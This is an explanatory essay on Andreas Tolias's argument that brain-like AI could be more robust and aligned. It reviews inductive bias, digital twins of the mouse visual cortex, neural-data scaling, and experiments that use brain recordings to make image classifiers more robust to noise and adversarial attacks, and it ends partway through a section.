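# Andreas Tolias's argument that brain-like AI could be more robust and aligned

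## What Tolias has argued, in his own papers, talks and interviews

Andreas Tolias is a neuroscientist at Stanford University. He studies how the brain processes what the eyes see and wants to use the answers to build better AI. He came to Stanford from Baylor College of Medicine, where he set up and ran a research centre for neuroscience and AI, according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*. He is now a co-founding director of the Enigma Project, whose staff train large AI models on recordings of brain activity.

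Since at least 2019, Tolias has argued that AI systems do badly in unfamiliar situations because they lack assumptions built into brains, and that neuroscientists can help supply them. In 2024 he also endorsed a much broader claim, that the human brain is a good model for safe AI. He has said a good deal about robustness but very little about human values, although people who hear both claims may conclude that brain-like AI would be both more robust and better aligned with those values.

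### The basic terms

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build AI and AI to study the brain. It would include a camera program whose design copies the eye's wiring and a program that sorts brain recordings.

Robustness is safe and correct behaviour on unexpected, corrupted or adversarial inputs. A robust taxi driver, for example, stays on the road in fog. Alignment is an AI system's pursuit of what people intend and value. An aligned taxi driver takes you where you asked to go, by a fair route. A system can be robust without being aligned, like a skilled driver who overcharges passengers.

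Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on inputs that differ markedly from the training data, as a person who learned to drive in a desert must do in her first snowstorm. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, to make a model get it wrong. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), the roadmap that Tolias co-wrote, includes an example with a photograph of a chihuahua. After a change that no person would notice, a standard image classifier confidently labels the dog a microwave.

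In this field, a digital twin is a neural network that researchers train to predict how recorded neurons respond to stimuli, not a copy of a whole mind. In *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, Bai (2025) compares experiments on such a model to a pilot's practice in a flight simulator.

The whole argument depends on inductive bias, meaning everything in a learner's structure and learning rule that determines how it generalizes from its training data. For example, a toddler who hears the word "cup" used for one red cup will soon use it for a blue one. She generalizes by shape rather than colour, although her single example didn't favour either.

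### The 2019 argument

Tolias's fullest statement is *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz et al., 2019), a perspective article in *Neuron* that he wrote with Fabian Sinz, Xaq Pitkow, Jacob Reimer and Matthias Bethge. They begin by observing that artificial networks lag behind brains in generalizing to new situations, and they trace the gap to inductive bias.

The reasoning begins with an old problem, which a little algebra makes plain. Suppose a learner sees three points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

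y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

whatever the number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6c, which can be anything at all. Every one of these solutions fits the training data perfectly. A learner that answers "3" does so because it favours straight lines, and it did not get that preference from the three points.

Neural networks have the same freedom on a vastly larger scale. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* contrasts two extreme solutions to a task, one that captures how the data arise and one that memorizes every pair of input and output. Both can score well after enough training, but only a learner with the first can handle new tasks of similar structure.

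Sinz and colleagues define inductive bias as the combined effect of the features that distinguish one learning algorithm from another, such as network architecture and learning rule. They write that when training data are identical, these features cause the differences in generalization. This is close to true by definition, because if two learners see the same data and then behave differently, the difference must lie in the learners. Their comparison of artificial networks with brains is an empirical claim. Artificial networks, they write, have "rather nonspecific biases" and often exploit patterns that hold only in the training set. A network that learns to recognize cows from photographs of pastures may rely on the grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Brains constantly cope with "comparatively drastic changes in the sensory input".

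This argument has a gap, because brains and networks never receive identical training data. A child has had years of continuous sight, sound and touch, much of it from things she chose to do, while a network for sorting images is trained on labelled photographs. Some of the brain's advantage could come from that experience and not from better biases. Mineault and colleagues concede that training on internet-scale data has eased the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which gives this alternative some support. They answer that data can never cover everything, because the number of possible combinations of events grows exponentially. Their example is a self-driving car that meets a child running into the street, in a snowstorm, at a broken traffic light. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that some good bias is needed, not that the brain is the best place to look for one.

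Sinz and colleagues do look there, and they hope that neuroscience can provide constraints of two kinds. One kind applies to representations, the patterns of internal activity that a system produces for each input. If a brain treats two images as similar and a network treats them as unrelated, training can penalize the mismatch. In symbols, the network minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ · (mismatch with neural data)

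where λ sets how much the brain's pattern counts against the task itself. Among the many solutions that do the task, this favours those whose internal patterns resemble the brain's. Mineault and colleagues use the name neural data augmentation for methods of this family, and several groups have tried them on image classifiers.

Constraints on architecture limit which networks are possible before training starts. A wiring diagram of the brain is the obvious source for such constraints. On Bluesky, Tolias (2025) announced the results of MICrONS, a project in which he and his collaborators recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse and then mapped their wiring with an electron microscope. To design an AI system from such a map, researchers would still have to decide which connections matter for generalization and which merely reflect the needs of a living mouse.

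The 2019 abstract offers only "several ideas about how neuroscience can guide the quest for better inductive biases" and contains nothing about human values.

### Interviews, talks and profiles

Tolias discussed the same ideas the next year in a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence with Andreas Tolias* (2020). Its summary lists the role of interpretability and the difference between inductive bias and model bias among the topics. In statistics, model bias is the error that comes from a model being too rigid to fit the truth, as when a straight line is fitted to curved data. Inductive bias is a preference among solutions, and every learner needs one. When Tolias asks for better biases, he is asking for better preferences, which don't necessarily make a model more rigid.

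Middlebrooks (2024), in *Kenneth Harris and Andreas Tolias explain how artificial intelligence has informed their neuroscience research*, asks the two neuroscientists during a NeuroAI workshop how AI has changed their work. Tolias talks mostly about AI as a tool for modelling the brain. He calls building intelligent systems "a much harder thing" and mentions "generalization, robustness, adversarial robustness" when he compares brains with AI.

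Later, Tolias says that he owns a Tesla and admires how it drives, but that it runs on "a neural network that nobody really understands in a classical scientific way". People now build such complex systems in many fields, he says, and "I do think there's some danger here." He had earlier used nearly the same words about the temptation for neuroscientists to treat a working model as the end of the job. When Harris asks whether he means science or the state of the world, Tolias says he means AI in general. He compares the present with the Industrial Revolution, when engineers built the first steam engines without understanding them and the engines "used to blow up all the time". The engines became safer once people took measurements and discovered the laws of thermodynamics.

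This is a good argument about safety, but it differs from the 2019 one. Thermodynamics made boilers safer without making them resemble anything in nature. If the analogy holds, we need a theory of how AI works, and that theory would help with a network of any design. Brain-likeness would matter only if brain-like networks were easier to understand. Harris had already given a reason to doubt that they are, suggesting that perhaps nobody will ever understand the brain, just as nobody understands a deep network.

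In response to that worry, Tolias says he hopes researchers can first build a model that predicts neurons' responses very well, then run experiments on it that would be too long for any animal, and finally extract a simpler principle. His one example comes from the primary visual cortex, where his group used a deep network to work out how the surroundings of an image patch change a neuron's response to the patch. The relationship they found differed from the textbook one, and they could check it in living brains. They then built a simpler model, based on the statistics of natural images, to explain it.

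The two men also differed on how much of the brain's detail matters for intelligence. Tolias suggested, as "one possibility", that one can understand intelligence at the level of representations and ignore ion channels and the fine branches of neurons. Harris predicted that a person whose neurons were all swapped for the simple units of an artificial network would be severely impaired. This disagreement matters a good deal for the 2019 argument because, if the brain's useful biases depend on cellular detail, recordings of neural activity may transfer them to an AI system only in part.

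That day, Tolias said that language models had improved only a little in the previous two years and that the big companies were "just running out of data to train the models". But AI has advanced enormously since then. That weakens one reason for turning to the brain, that AI would stall without it, but it doesn't settle whether today's systems are as robust as the brain.

His talks have shifted further towards studying the brain. Tolias (2024) reused the title of the *Neuron* article for a Frankfurt lecture, *A Less Artificial Intelligence*, but in the abstract AI helps neuroscience rather than the reverse. He applies interpretability tools from AI research to digital twins, then checks the findings in real brains through closed-loop experiments. His 2025 workshop abstract, *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, is also about modelling neural data. So is *Foundation Models of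 the Brain* (Tolias, 2026), his abstract for a March 2026 seminar at Rockefeller University, in which he promises "limitless in silico experiments" and does not mention AI safety.

Tolias still returns to the old theme in his remarks to the press. When his group published its twin of the mouse visual cortex in 2025, SciTechDaily quoted him as saying that "the seed of intelligence is the ability to generalize robustly" and that the "holy grail" is to generalize beyond the training distribution.

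Institutional pages make slightly stronger claims than he does. Stanford University's profile *Andreas Tolias* describes the aim of his work as AI systems that are "smarter, more robust, trustworthy, and efficient". The Simons Foundation's version includes "inherently interpretable" but omits trustworthiness. Stanford University's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an undated interview with his laboratory, mentions only "more efficient computer vision" as the hoped-for benefit to AI.

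Stanford University's 2025 job advertisement *Machine Learning Research Scientist (1 Year Fixed Term)* presents the Enigma Project as a resource for "aligning artificial intelligence models with human-like neural representations". "Aligning" here is a technical term for matching two patterns of activity. A network could match the human visual cortex perfectly and still have no tendency to do what anyone wants. There is no known personal statement by Tolias from 2025 or 2026 on aligning AI with human values.

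### The 2024 roadmap

Tolias is linked to AI safety mainly through the roadmap, which first appeared in November 2024 and was revised in April 2025. It has 15 authors from universities, foundations and research institutes. The corresponding author is Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation, and Tolias is listed fourteenth. The statements in it are the group's, so it would be a mistake to quote them as Tolias's own.

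Mineault and colleagues call humans "an attractive model for AI safety" because people are the only known agents with general intelligence, behave robustly in situations far from their experience, explore the world safely, and can cooperate. They attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. They argue that evolution shaped the brain to constrain behaviour so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. They call the result a "natural alignment" and consider its biological basis worth studying. They acknowledge that humans also wage war, and propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation.

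They sort their proposals using a scheme that DeepMind, the AI company, introduced in 2018. In this scheme, robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, which includes recognizing when the system itself is uncertain. Specification means getting a system to "do what we mean, not what we say", so that it solves the real task instead of exploiting a loophole in the instructions. Assurance means being able to verify that a system works as intended, for instance by looking inside it. What most people call alignment falls mainly under specification.

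Of the roadmap's eight proposals, the closest to Tolias's own research is to build digital twins of sensory systems, find out how they achieve robustness, and put the same mechanisms into AI. Mineault and colleagues classify it as a robustness proposal. They also explain why networks lack robustness, in a way that fits the 2019 argument well. Some features of an image remain predictive when conditions change, and others do not. Both kinds predict equally well on familiar data, but there are far more fragile ones, so a network optimized for accuracy on that data will probably come to depend on them. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brains avoided this through "an incomprehensibly large evolutionary search" for biases that hold up in the real world.

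Three other proposals are close to his work. Training AI systems partly on brain data is meant to help with both specification and robustness. Using neuroscience methods to study the inner workings of AI systems belongs under assurance, as would the steam engine example. The most ambitious proposal is the embodied digital twin, which simulates an animal's or a person's brain activity, body and behaviour together. The hope is to derive human-like safety properties from this simulation.

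The work on perception addresses alignment directly at only one point. Mineault and colleagues warn that an AI that senses the world differently from people may misread human instructions in an unfamiliar setting. A better model of human perception would help it understand what the instructions meant. That seems right, but an AI can understand an instruction without being disposed to follow it, and it would need the same understanding to deceive people.

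Tolias and his co-authors also acknowledge the limits of neural data alone. After running their own simulations, they see "a rather narrow direct path" from such data to more robust networks, and they put more hope in principles that could inspire new algorithms.

### The argument in five premises

Tolias has never set out the full case for robust and aligned brain-like AI in one place, so the argument below combines points from his papers, talks and interviews.

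1. Training data leave open how a learner will behave on new inputs, and its inductive bias settles the matter. Tolias has stated this himself, with his four co-authors of 2019.

2. Brains generalize better than artificial networks because they have better inductive biases. This too he has stated himself, in the same article.

3. Researchers can carry some of those biases into AI by using neuroscience to constrain its representations and architecture. He stated this in 2019 as a direction for research, and in 2024 he co-signed a more detailed and more guarded version.

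4. An AI system that perceived and generalized as people do would be safer, because it would fail less often on unexpected inputs and misread fewer instructions. He has co-signed this in the roadmap.

5. Such a system would also pursue what people intend and value. This is a reconstruction. The roadmap's talk of "natural alignment" leans towards it, but its authors would copy only selected human traits and do not claim that values come along with robust perception. Without this premise the argument reaches robustness and stops there.

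## Models that predict brain activity: what they show and how they scale

Researchers have to identify the brain's inductive biases before they can copy them into an AI system. Tolias hopes to find them by experimenting on digital twins. There is now good evidence that twins can be accurate, but much less evidence that they make the biases easy to find.

### How a digital twin works

To build a digital twin of the visual cortex, researchers show an animal videos and record its neurons with a microscope or electrodes, while cameras track its eyes and behaviour. They then train a neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the same video and behaviour.

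Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe a twin of the mouse visual cortex on which Tolias was senior author. It has four parts:

1. The perspective module works out what the mouse really saw. A mouse that glances left gets a different view of the same screen, so this module combines eye tracking with the geometry of the set-up.
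2. The modulation module turns running and pupil size into an estimate of the animal's state, because an alert mouse's neurons respond differently from a drowsy one's.
3. The core, which is by far the largest part, extracts features such as edges and movement from the video.
4. The readout turns those features into a prediction for each neuron. It looks at the features in one spot of the visual field and adds them up, using weights that belong to that neuron alone.

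For a single neuron, the last step is

predicted response = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

where the h's are the core's features at the neuron's spot and the w's are its weights. Suppose that one neuron responds to vertical edges at the top of the screen and another to vertical edges at the bottom. They can share the core's edge feature and differ only in where they look for it.

Training adjusts all four parts together until the predictions match the recordings. The model uses the same core to predict every neuron, so the core captures what thousands of neurons have in common. Mineault and colleagues therefore regard it as the most valuable part, a sort of average sensory system. If a twin contains the brain's useful biases, they should be in the core.

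### What the mouse model can do

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core on data from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of video. Bai reports that the clips came from action films such as *Mad Max* because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system.

To score the model, the researchers measured the correlation between its predictions and the neurons' real responses to videos it had never received. They then divided this by the correlation a perfect model could reach despite the neurons' noise. Their design beat the previous best model by 25–46% on that model's own data, even without pooling data across mice.

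To test the model on new animals, Wang and colleagues froze the trained core and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice. They compared these twins with complete models trained on each new mouse alone. The twins with the trained core needed less than 30 minutes of recording to score above 0.65 on natural videos, while the models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. Mineault and colleagues report that 16 minutes of data from a new mouse with the trained core was as useful as 76 minutes without it.

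The twins also generalized out of distribution, predicting responses to kinds of images that were absent from all their training: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of moving dots. On the stripes, they scored above 0.55 with 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the models trained from scratch needed over an hour.

However, this result supports the 2019 argument about inductive bias less than it might seem to. The two sets of models differed only in the core, which had learned from eight other mice in one case and from the new mouse alone in the other, so more data made the difference. Tolias told Bai that the twins were "impressively accurate because they were trained on such large datasets". For the new mouse, a frozen core does work as an inductive bias, since it limits what the rest of the model can learn, but that bias was learned from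 a large amount of data, as are a language model's useful habits.

The model's ability to predict anatomy is better evidence that it captured something about the brain. Wang and colleagues applied it to the mouse whose wiring the MICrONS team had mapped. The recordings averaged only 42 minutes, and the ready-made core raised the typical score from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Although the model was trained only on neural activity, it could distinguish types of neuron that anatomists identify by shape. In companion studies, it also predicted features of the neurons' branches and which neurons connect to which.

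Researchers already knew that similar neurons tend to connect. In one of those studies, the twin helped them find a new rule, which is that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to the same kind of stimulus than if they respond to the same part of the visual field. Tolias hopes to extract principles like this, although this one describes wiring and is far from explaining how vision stays reliable in fog.

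### More data or bigger models?

Language models improved for years as companies made them larger and gave them more text. Tolias's group has tested whether brain models follow the same pattern. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 323 recording sessions in 73 mice. The data include more than 2.3 million neurons and 150 billion individual measurements of activity.

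They trained the network by hiding part of the record, for instance one second of activity from 3,072 neurons, and having it reconstruct the missing part from what was left. That could be the video, the activity of other neurons or activity from the preceding seconds. In other rounds they hid the mouse's running and pupil movements. The resulting model can predict responses to a video, forecast neural activity and infer behaviour from neural activity, and it beat specialized models at nearly all of these tasks.

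More data improved performance at every model size. Increasing model size helped at first, then made little further difference. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is the bottleneck, even for models of the mouse visual cortex, which they call relatively simple. They also suggest that bigger datasets might bring sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models. This is a hope, since steady improvement so far doesn't show that a jump is coming.

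Willeke and colleagues review conflicting results from other groups. In 2025, Ye and colleagues found that differences between recordings limit the benefits of scale in models of the motor cortex. In 2023, Antonello and colleagues saw no levelling off with scale when they predicted brain scans of people listening to language. The most important result here is Gokce and Schrimpf's 2024 finding that, as they enlarged their vision models, the models' behaviour kept getting closer to that of the animals or people they were compared with, but the models' match to neurons levelled off. If this holds generally, an AI system can act more like us without its internal workings becoming more like our brains.

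The Enigma Project has kept growing. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on up to 64 specialized chips. A Stanford University interview with the laboratory gives larger figures: more than 300 mice, more than 200 billion data points, and models with several billion parameters trained on 128 chips. If Willeke and colleagues are right, the data from the additional mice will improve the models more than the additional parameters will.

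### A scaling law for twins

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mice and macaque monkeys to estimate how much recording a good digital twin would take. They measure accuracy by the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE. If you show a monkey the same photograph ten times, a neuron will fire a little differently each time, and no model based only on the image can predict those differences. FEVE excludes them and counts only the variation that depends on the image. A model with a FEVE of 0.8 captures 80% of that variation.

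They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply accuracy climbs, and c shifts the curve left or right. When extended, the curves reach 80% at 3 hours of recording for the macaque's primary visual cortex (V1), 8 hours for the mouse's, and 26 hours for V4, a later stage of the macaque's visual system. A session with modern electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, so recording enough data from V4 would take several days.

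These figures are encouraging, given that neuroscientists once estimated that they didn't know what 85% of V1 was doing. But Mineault and colleagues point out that the studies mostly used natural images and tested their models on images similar to the training ones, which they call a best case. An argument about unfamiliar inputs needs tests on images unlike the training ones.

The hours are for learning the readout of a single neuron, and the core is far hungrier. When Mineault and colleagues fitted their law to an earlier set of mouse experiments, they got a = 1.13 for the readout and a = 0.15 for the core. To see what that means, we need the base of the logarithm. In their appendix they derive the same curve from a simple regression model, and the derivation works only with natural logarithms. With that base, the law becomes

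FEVE / (1 − FEVE) = e^c · t^a

so ten times more data multiplies the left-hand side by 10^a. Say that the readout and the core both start at 50%, where the left-hand side is 1. For the readout, it rises to 10^1.13, or about 13.5, which is a FEVE of 93%. For the core, it rises to 10^0.15, or about 1.41, and the score goes from 50% to only 59%.

Getting from 50% to 80% means raising the left-hand side from 1 to 4. This takes about 3.4 times more data for the readout, but about 10,000 times more for the core. A poor core also limits everything built on it, because recording more from one neuron can't make up for features that the core lacks.

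I would not take the 10,000 literally, as it stretches a fit to one set of experiments far beyond the data.

Better designs and more informative images could each lower the number. A core can also learn from many animals at once, because the amount of its training data depends on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons.

Still, the supply of data grows slowly compared with AI. Mineault and colleagues estimated how fast the number of neurons that scientists can record at once is growing, and they cite an estimate for AI computing power. The last column extends each trend for a decade:

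| | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | about 4 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | about 76 times |
| Computing power for AI | 6–10 months | about 4,000 to 1,000,000 times |

By the same law, 76 times more data would raise a core from 50% to about 66%. A 10,000-fold increase would take about 21 years at the pace of imaging and nearly 70 at the pace of electrodes. Laboratories can speed this up by pooling sessions, as Enigma does, and Mineault and colleagues think that enough funding could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. But timing is a serious problem for the safety case, because if it takes twenty years to learn the necessary lessons from the brain, the AI systems that needed them may be long out of use.

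### From mice to people

Mice see at low resolution and mainly notice movement, so even a perfect digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex would be a poor guide to reading road signs. The roadmap's case for safety depends on human perception. Tolias told Bai that he expects digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain" eventually, and his group plans to extend its work to primates.

Mineault and colleagues call the path to humans "more speculative". Scientists rarely place electrodes in a person's visual cortex, so they mostly rely on scanners. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, and each point in the image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Mineault and colleagues add that a wide variety of models fit fMRI data equally well. This is a difficulty for Tolias's argument, because if a robust network and a fragile one both match the scan, we can't tell from the scan which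 one the brain resembles.

In November 2026, Stanford launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. The team will combine powerful fMRI scanners, which show where brain activity happens, with a wearable helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields to show when the activity happens. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

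The project's leaders hope to get around the blurriness of scans. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour may reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scan does, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Testing this would require comparing the model's output with recordings from inside the brain.

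It is unclear whether Tolias has a part in the project, but his mouse twin was a precedent for it. Weiler opened a 2025 podcast, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, with that work, then asked Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher now involved in the project, what a human version would take. Yamins described medical goals, such as finding where to aim magnetic stimulation in people with depression. He said such a model would have no personality and would not rival people in complex decisions. It would therefore contain little of what we usually mean by human values.

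Meta's TRIBE models, now in a second version, predict human fMRI responses from video, sound and language. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced in August that Meta is also funding a separate fMRI study of vision.

### Does prediction bring understanding?

Even an excellent digital twin of the human visual cortex would be nearly as hard to understand as the brain. To improve other AI systems, researchers would still have to find out which of the twin's features make perception robust.

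Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's corresponding author, debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) explains that they also discussed whether an explanation requires modelling the body. That question applies directly to Enigma's data, because the mice in OmniMouse ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the models learned from animals that couldn't explore.

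Yamins distinguishes two approaches in his interview with Weiler. Researchers have long trained networks on tasks such as recognizing objects and then found that the networks' internal workings resemble the brain's. That provides a theory of why the brain is as it is, namely that evolution shaped it for similar tasks. Training directly on brain data gives a closer fit but doesn't provide such a theory. Tolias's answer is to experiment on the twin until a simpler principle emerges. His work on V1 and the wiring rule shows that this can succeed, though neither result is about robustness.

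Models with equally good scores can also differ in important ways. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes a harder test, in which researchers used models to design images that would drive a monkey's neurons to chosen levels of firing. Leading models had seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but this test revealed differences between them. Such models could easily differ on adversarial examples too, since people also design those on purpose.

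Another worry is that ordinary AI may already be about as brain-like as brain data could make it. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, discusses the hypothesis that networks converge on the same representations when they learn from enough varied data, and that the brain's visual representations are another example. If this were exactly true, brain recordings would add little. Mineault regards convergence as the default and looks for where brains and networks still differ. Any useful bias would have to come from those differences.

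But there is strong reason not to treat accurate prediction of neurons as evidence of safety, because a network can predict them well and still be fragile. Yamins says that networks trained only to recognize objects predict visual neurons surprisingly well, yet this same kind of network mistakes a chihuahua for a microwave. A twin trained directly on neurons might do better, but when Mineault and colleagues wrote the roadmap, they knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then tested it on adversarial examples.

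## Experiments that train AI on brain data to make it more robust

Since 2019, several groups have tried a more modest version of that experiment using neural data augmentation, in which brain recordings influence how an ordinary image classifier represents images. These studies are the most direct tests of Tolias's claim that researchers can move the brain's inductive biases into AI. Most found that brain data made a classifier more robust. But later studies got much of the same benefit without brain data, and adversarial training protects networks from attack far better than brain data does.

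### How neural data augmentation works

Tolias was the senior author of an early study of this kind, *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took four steps:

1. They showed mice 5,100 grayscale photographs, for half a second each, and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1).
2. They trained a small digital twin on the recordings and used its predictions in place of the neurons' real responses, which vary a lot from one viewing to the next.
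3. They worked out which photographs the mouse's cortex treats as similar. Each photograph produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. If two lists rise and fall together, the pair gets a similarity close to 1. Unrelated lists get 0, and opposite ones get −1.
4. They trained a classifier on two tasks in alternation. It sorted photographs into categories, and it processed pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen. If its own similarity for a pair differed from the mouse's, the training added a penalty.

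The penalty for each pair was

penalty = (arctanh s₁ − arctanh s₂)²

where s₁ is the network's similarity and s₂ is the mouse's. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. Similarities of 0.90 and 0.95 end up about seven times as far apart as 0.10 and 0.15, so the network has to be most precise about pairs that the mouse's cortex treats as nearly identical.

The mouse data could only give the classifier a way of grouping images. The classifier couldn't learn from it what a truck is, because nobody had taught the mice that, and it never has to predict what a neuron does.

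### What the mouse data achieved

Li and colleagues tested the classifier on grayscale CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Under the heaviest random noise, it got about 50% right, while the same network without the mouse penalty got about 20%. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues report a gain of 22.5 percentage points for one noise level. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

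Any extra penalty might make a network more robust, so the researchers tried two others for comparison. One used the mouse similarities shuffled among the pairs of photographs, and the other used similarities from VGG, an ordinary image network. Both helped against noise, but less than the real mouse data did.

They also attacked the networks, searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would produce a wrong answer. The table gives the median size of that change, measured at the most altered pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A higher value means a more robust network.

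| Training | Smallest change that fooled the network |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 |
| VGG similarities | 0.0028 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| Real mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The real mouse data did best among the penalties, but around half of its improvement (0.0005 of 0.0009) also appeared with the shuffled data, which contained no information about how a mouse sees any particular photograph. Adversarial training did more than eight times as well as the mouse data. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and that it prepares a network for one type of attack and can leave it weaker against others, which is fair, but the difference in performance is still large.

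### The monkey experiment

Mice have poor eyesight, so monkeys are a better test. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques that had viewed 24,075 images. Tolias was a co-author, and the senior author was Fabian Sinz, who co-wrote the 2019 *Neuron* article with him. The team described the study as a first test of an idea from that article.

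They used a slightly different method, in which the network's early layers served two tasks at once, classifying images and predicting the monkeys' neural responses. As in the mouse study, the responses came from a model trained on the recordings. The researchers then tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion absent from its training, such as blur, noise and fog.

The network's score of 118% measures its accuracy relative to an ordinary network's. For each of 14 distortions, the researchers divided the network's accuracy by the ordinary network's, then averaged the ratios. If the ordinary network got 20% of the images right, a ratio of 118% would mean 23.6%. A version that used the raw recordings scored 109%. Mineault and colleagues list the study's accuracy gain as 9%, which matches this second version and is also a relative gain, not nine percentage points.

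The control is more convincing here than in the mouse study. Training on shuffled responses gave a score of 98%, slightly worse than training without brain data, so the benefit depended on how the monkeys' neurons responded to particular images. On some distortions, the network trained on the unshuffled responses performed almost as well as one whose early layers had been trained on those distortions.

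But accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%, and the model improved on only nine of the 14 distortions. Weather effects such as snow and fog were the only group with no overall gain. That is awkward for the argument, whose standard example is a car in a snowstorm. Safarani and colleagues say their models are still far behind the human visual system.

### Tests against deliberate attacks

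Unlike random noise or fog, an attacker searches for a network's weak spots. Dapello, Marques and colleagues used such attacks as their main test in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They first compared 30 existing networks and found that those that better predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons were also more robust to the attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

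They then built an artificial V1 and put it in front of ordinary classifiers. Its fixed filters detect edges, and their sizes and orientations come from published measurements of real neurons. It also adds random noise, as the brain does. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this raised one network's accuracy under their stronger attacks by 37 percentage points, according to Mineault and colleagues.

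Those attacks were still weak, changing a pixel by at most one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, allowed eight steps, the normal test on CIFAR-10. A small network with the artificial V1 then got 9.5% right, about the same as guessing among ten categories, while an adversarially trained one got 31.5%. On a second set of attacks, they scored 27.6% and 26.2%. The second set should have been harder, so the V1 network's higher score on it than on the first set suggests that the built-in noise disrupted the attacks.

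The noise is a problem for the biological interpretation. When Su and Kempe removed it, accuracy under the first attack fell below 1%. NeurIPS, which published the original study, noted in its review summary that the noise contributed the most. An attacker usually follows the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer. Noise blurs these gradients but doesn't necessarily improve the network's vision. Dapello and colleagues anticipated this objection and averaged several gradient samples at every step of the attack. They also found that much of the benefit remained when they turned the noise off only during the attack. They concluded that training with noise had made the later layers more robust.

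Su and Kempe also replaced the artificial V1 with wavelets, a standard mathematical way to split an image into patterns of different sizes, which required no measurements from monkeys. With a modest amount of plain random noise, this network got 20.7% right under attack, about twice the artificial V1's score, and scored nearly the same on clean images. However, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that front ends of this kind need to match real V1 to make networks more robust.

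Dapello and others later aligned a network with 188 neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision that matters for recognizing objects. Mineault and colleagues report that this raised accuracy under attack by about 21 points on images like those used in the recordings and 11 points on a different set of photographs. These attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.002, or half a brightness step.

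It is also unclear how robust the neurons are. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for finding small image changes that disturb individual sites in this same part of a monkey's brain. It suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as stable as those sites. If so, copying the responses of single neurons can't make AI much more robust than adversarial training does. Monkeys are not fooled by such images, so their robustness would have to come from how the brain combines many neurons, or from some later stage. A network that matches recordings neuron by neuron could easily miss that robustness.

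### A simulated brain

Mineault and colleagues tested how well neural data augmentation could work under ideal conditions. They replaced the brain with an artificial network, the "teacher", which they had made robust by adversarial training. Then they trained "student" networks to imitate it on a very simple artificial dataset, without any adversarial examples. One student learned only the teacher's answers. Another also had to match which inputs the teacher's internal layers represented similarly, just as Li and colleagues' classifier had to match the mouse's brain activity.

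With the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 45% |
| Answers and matched similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

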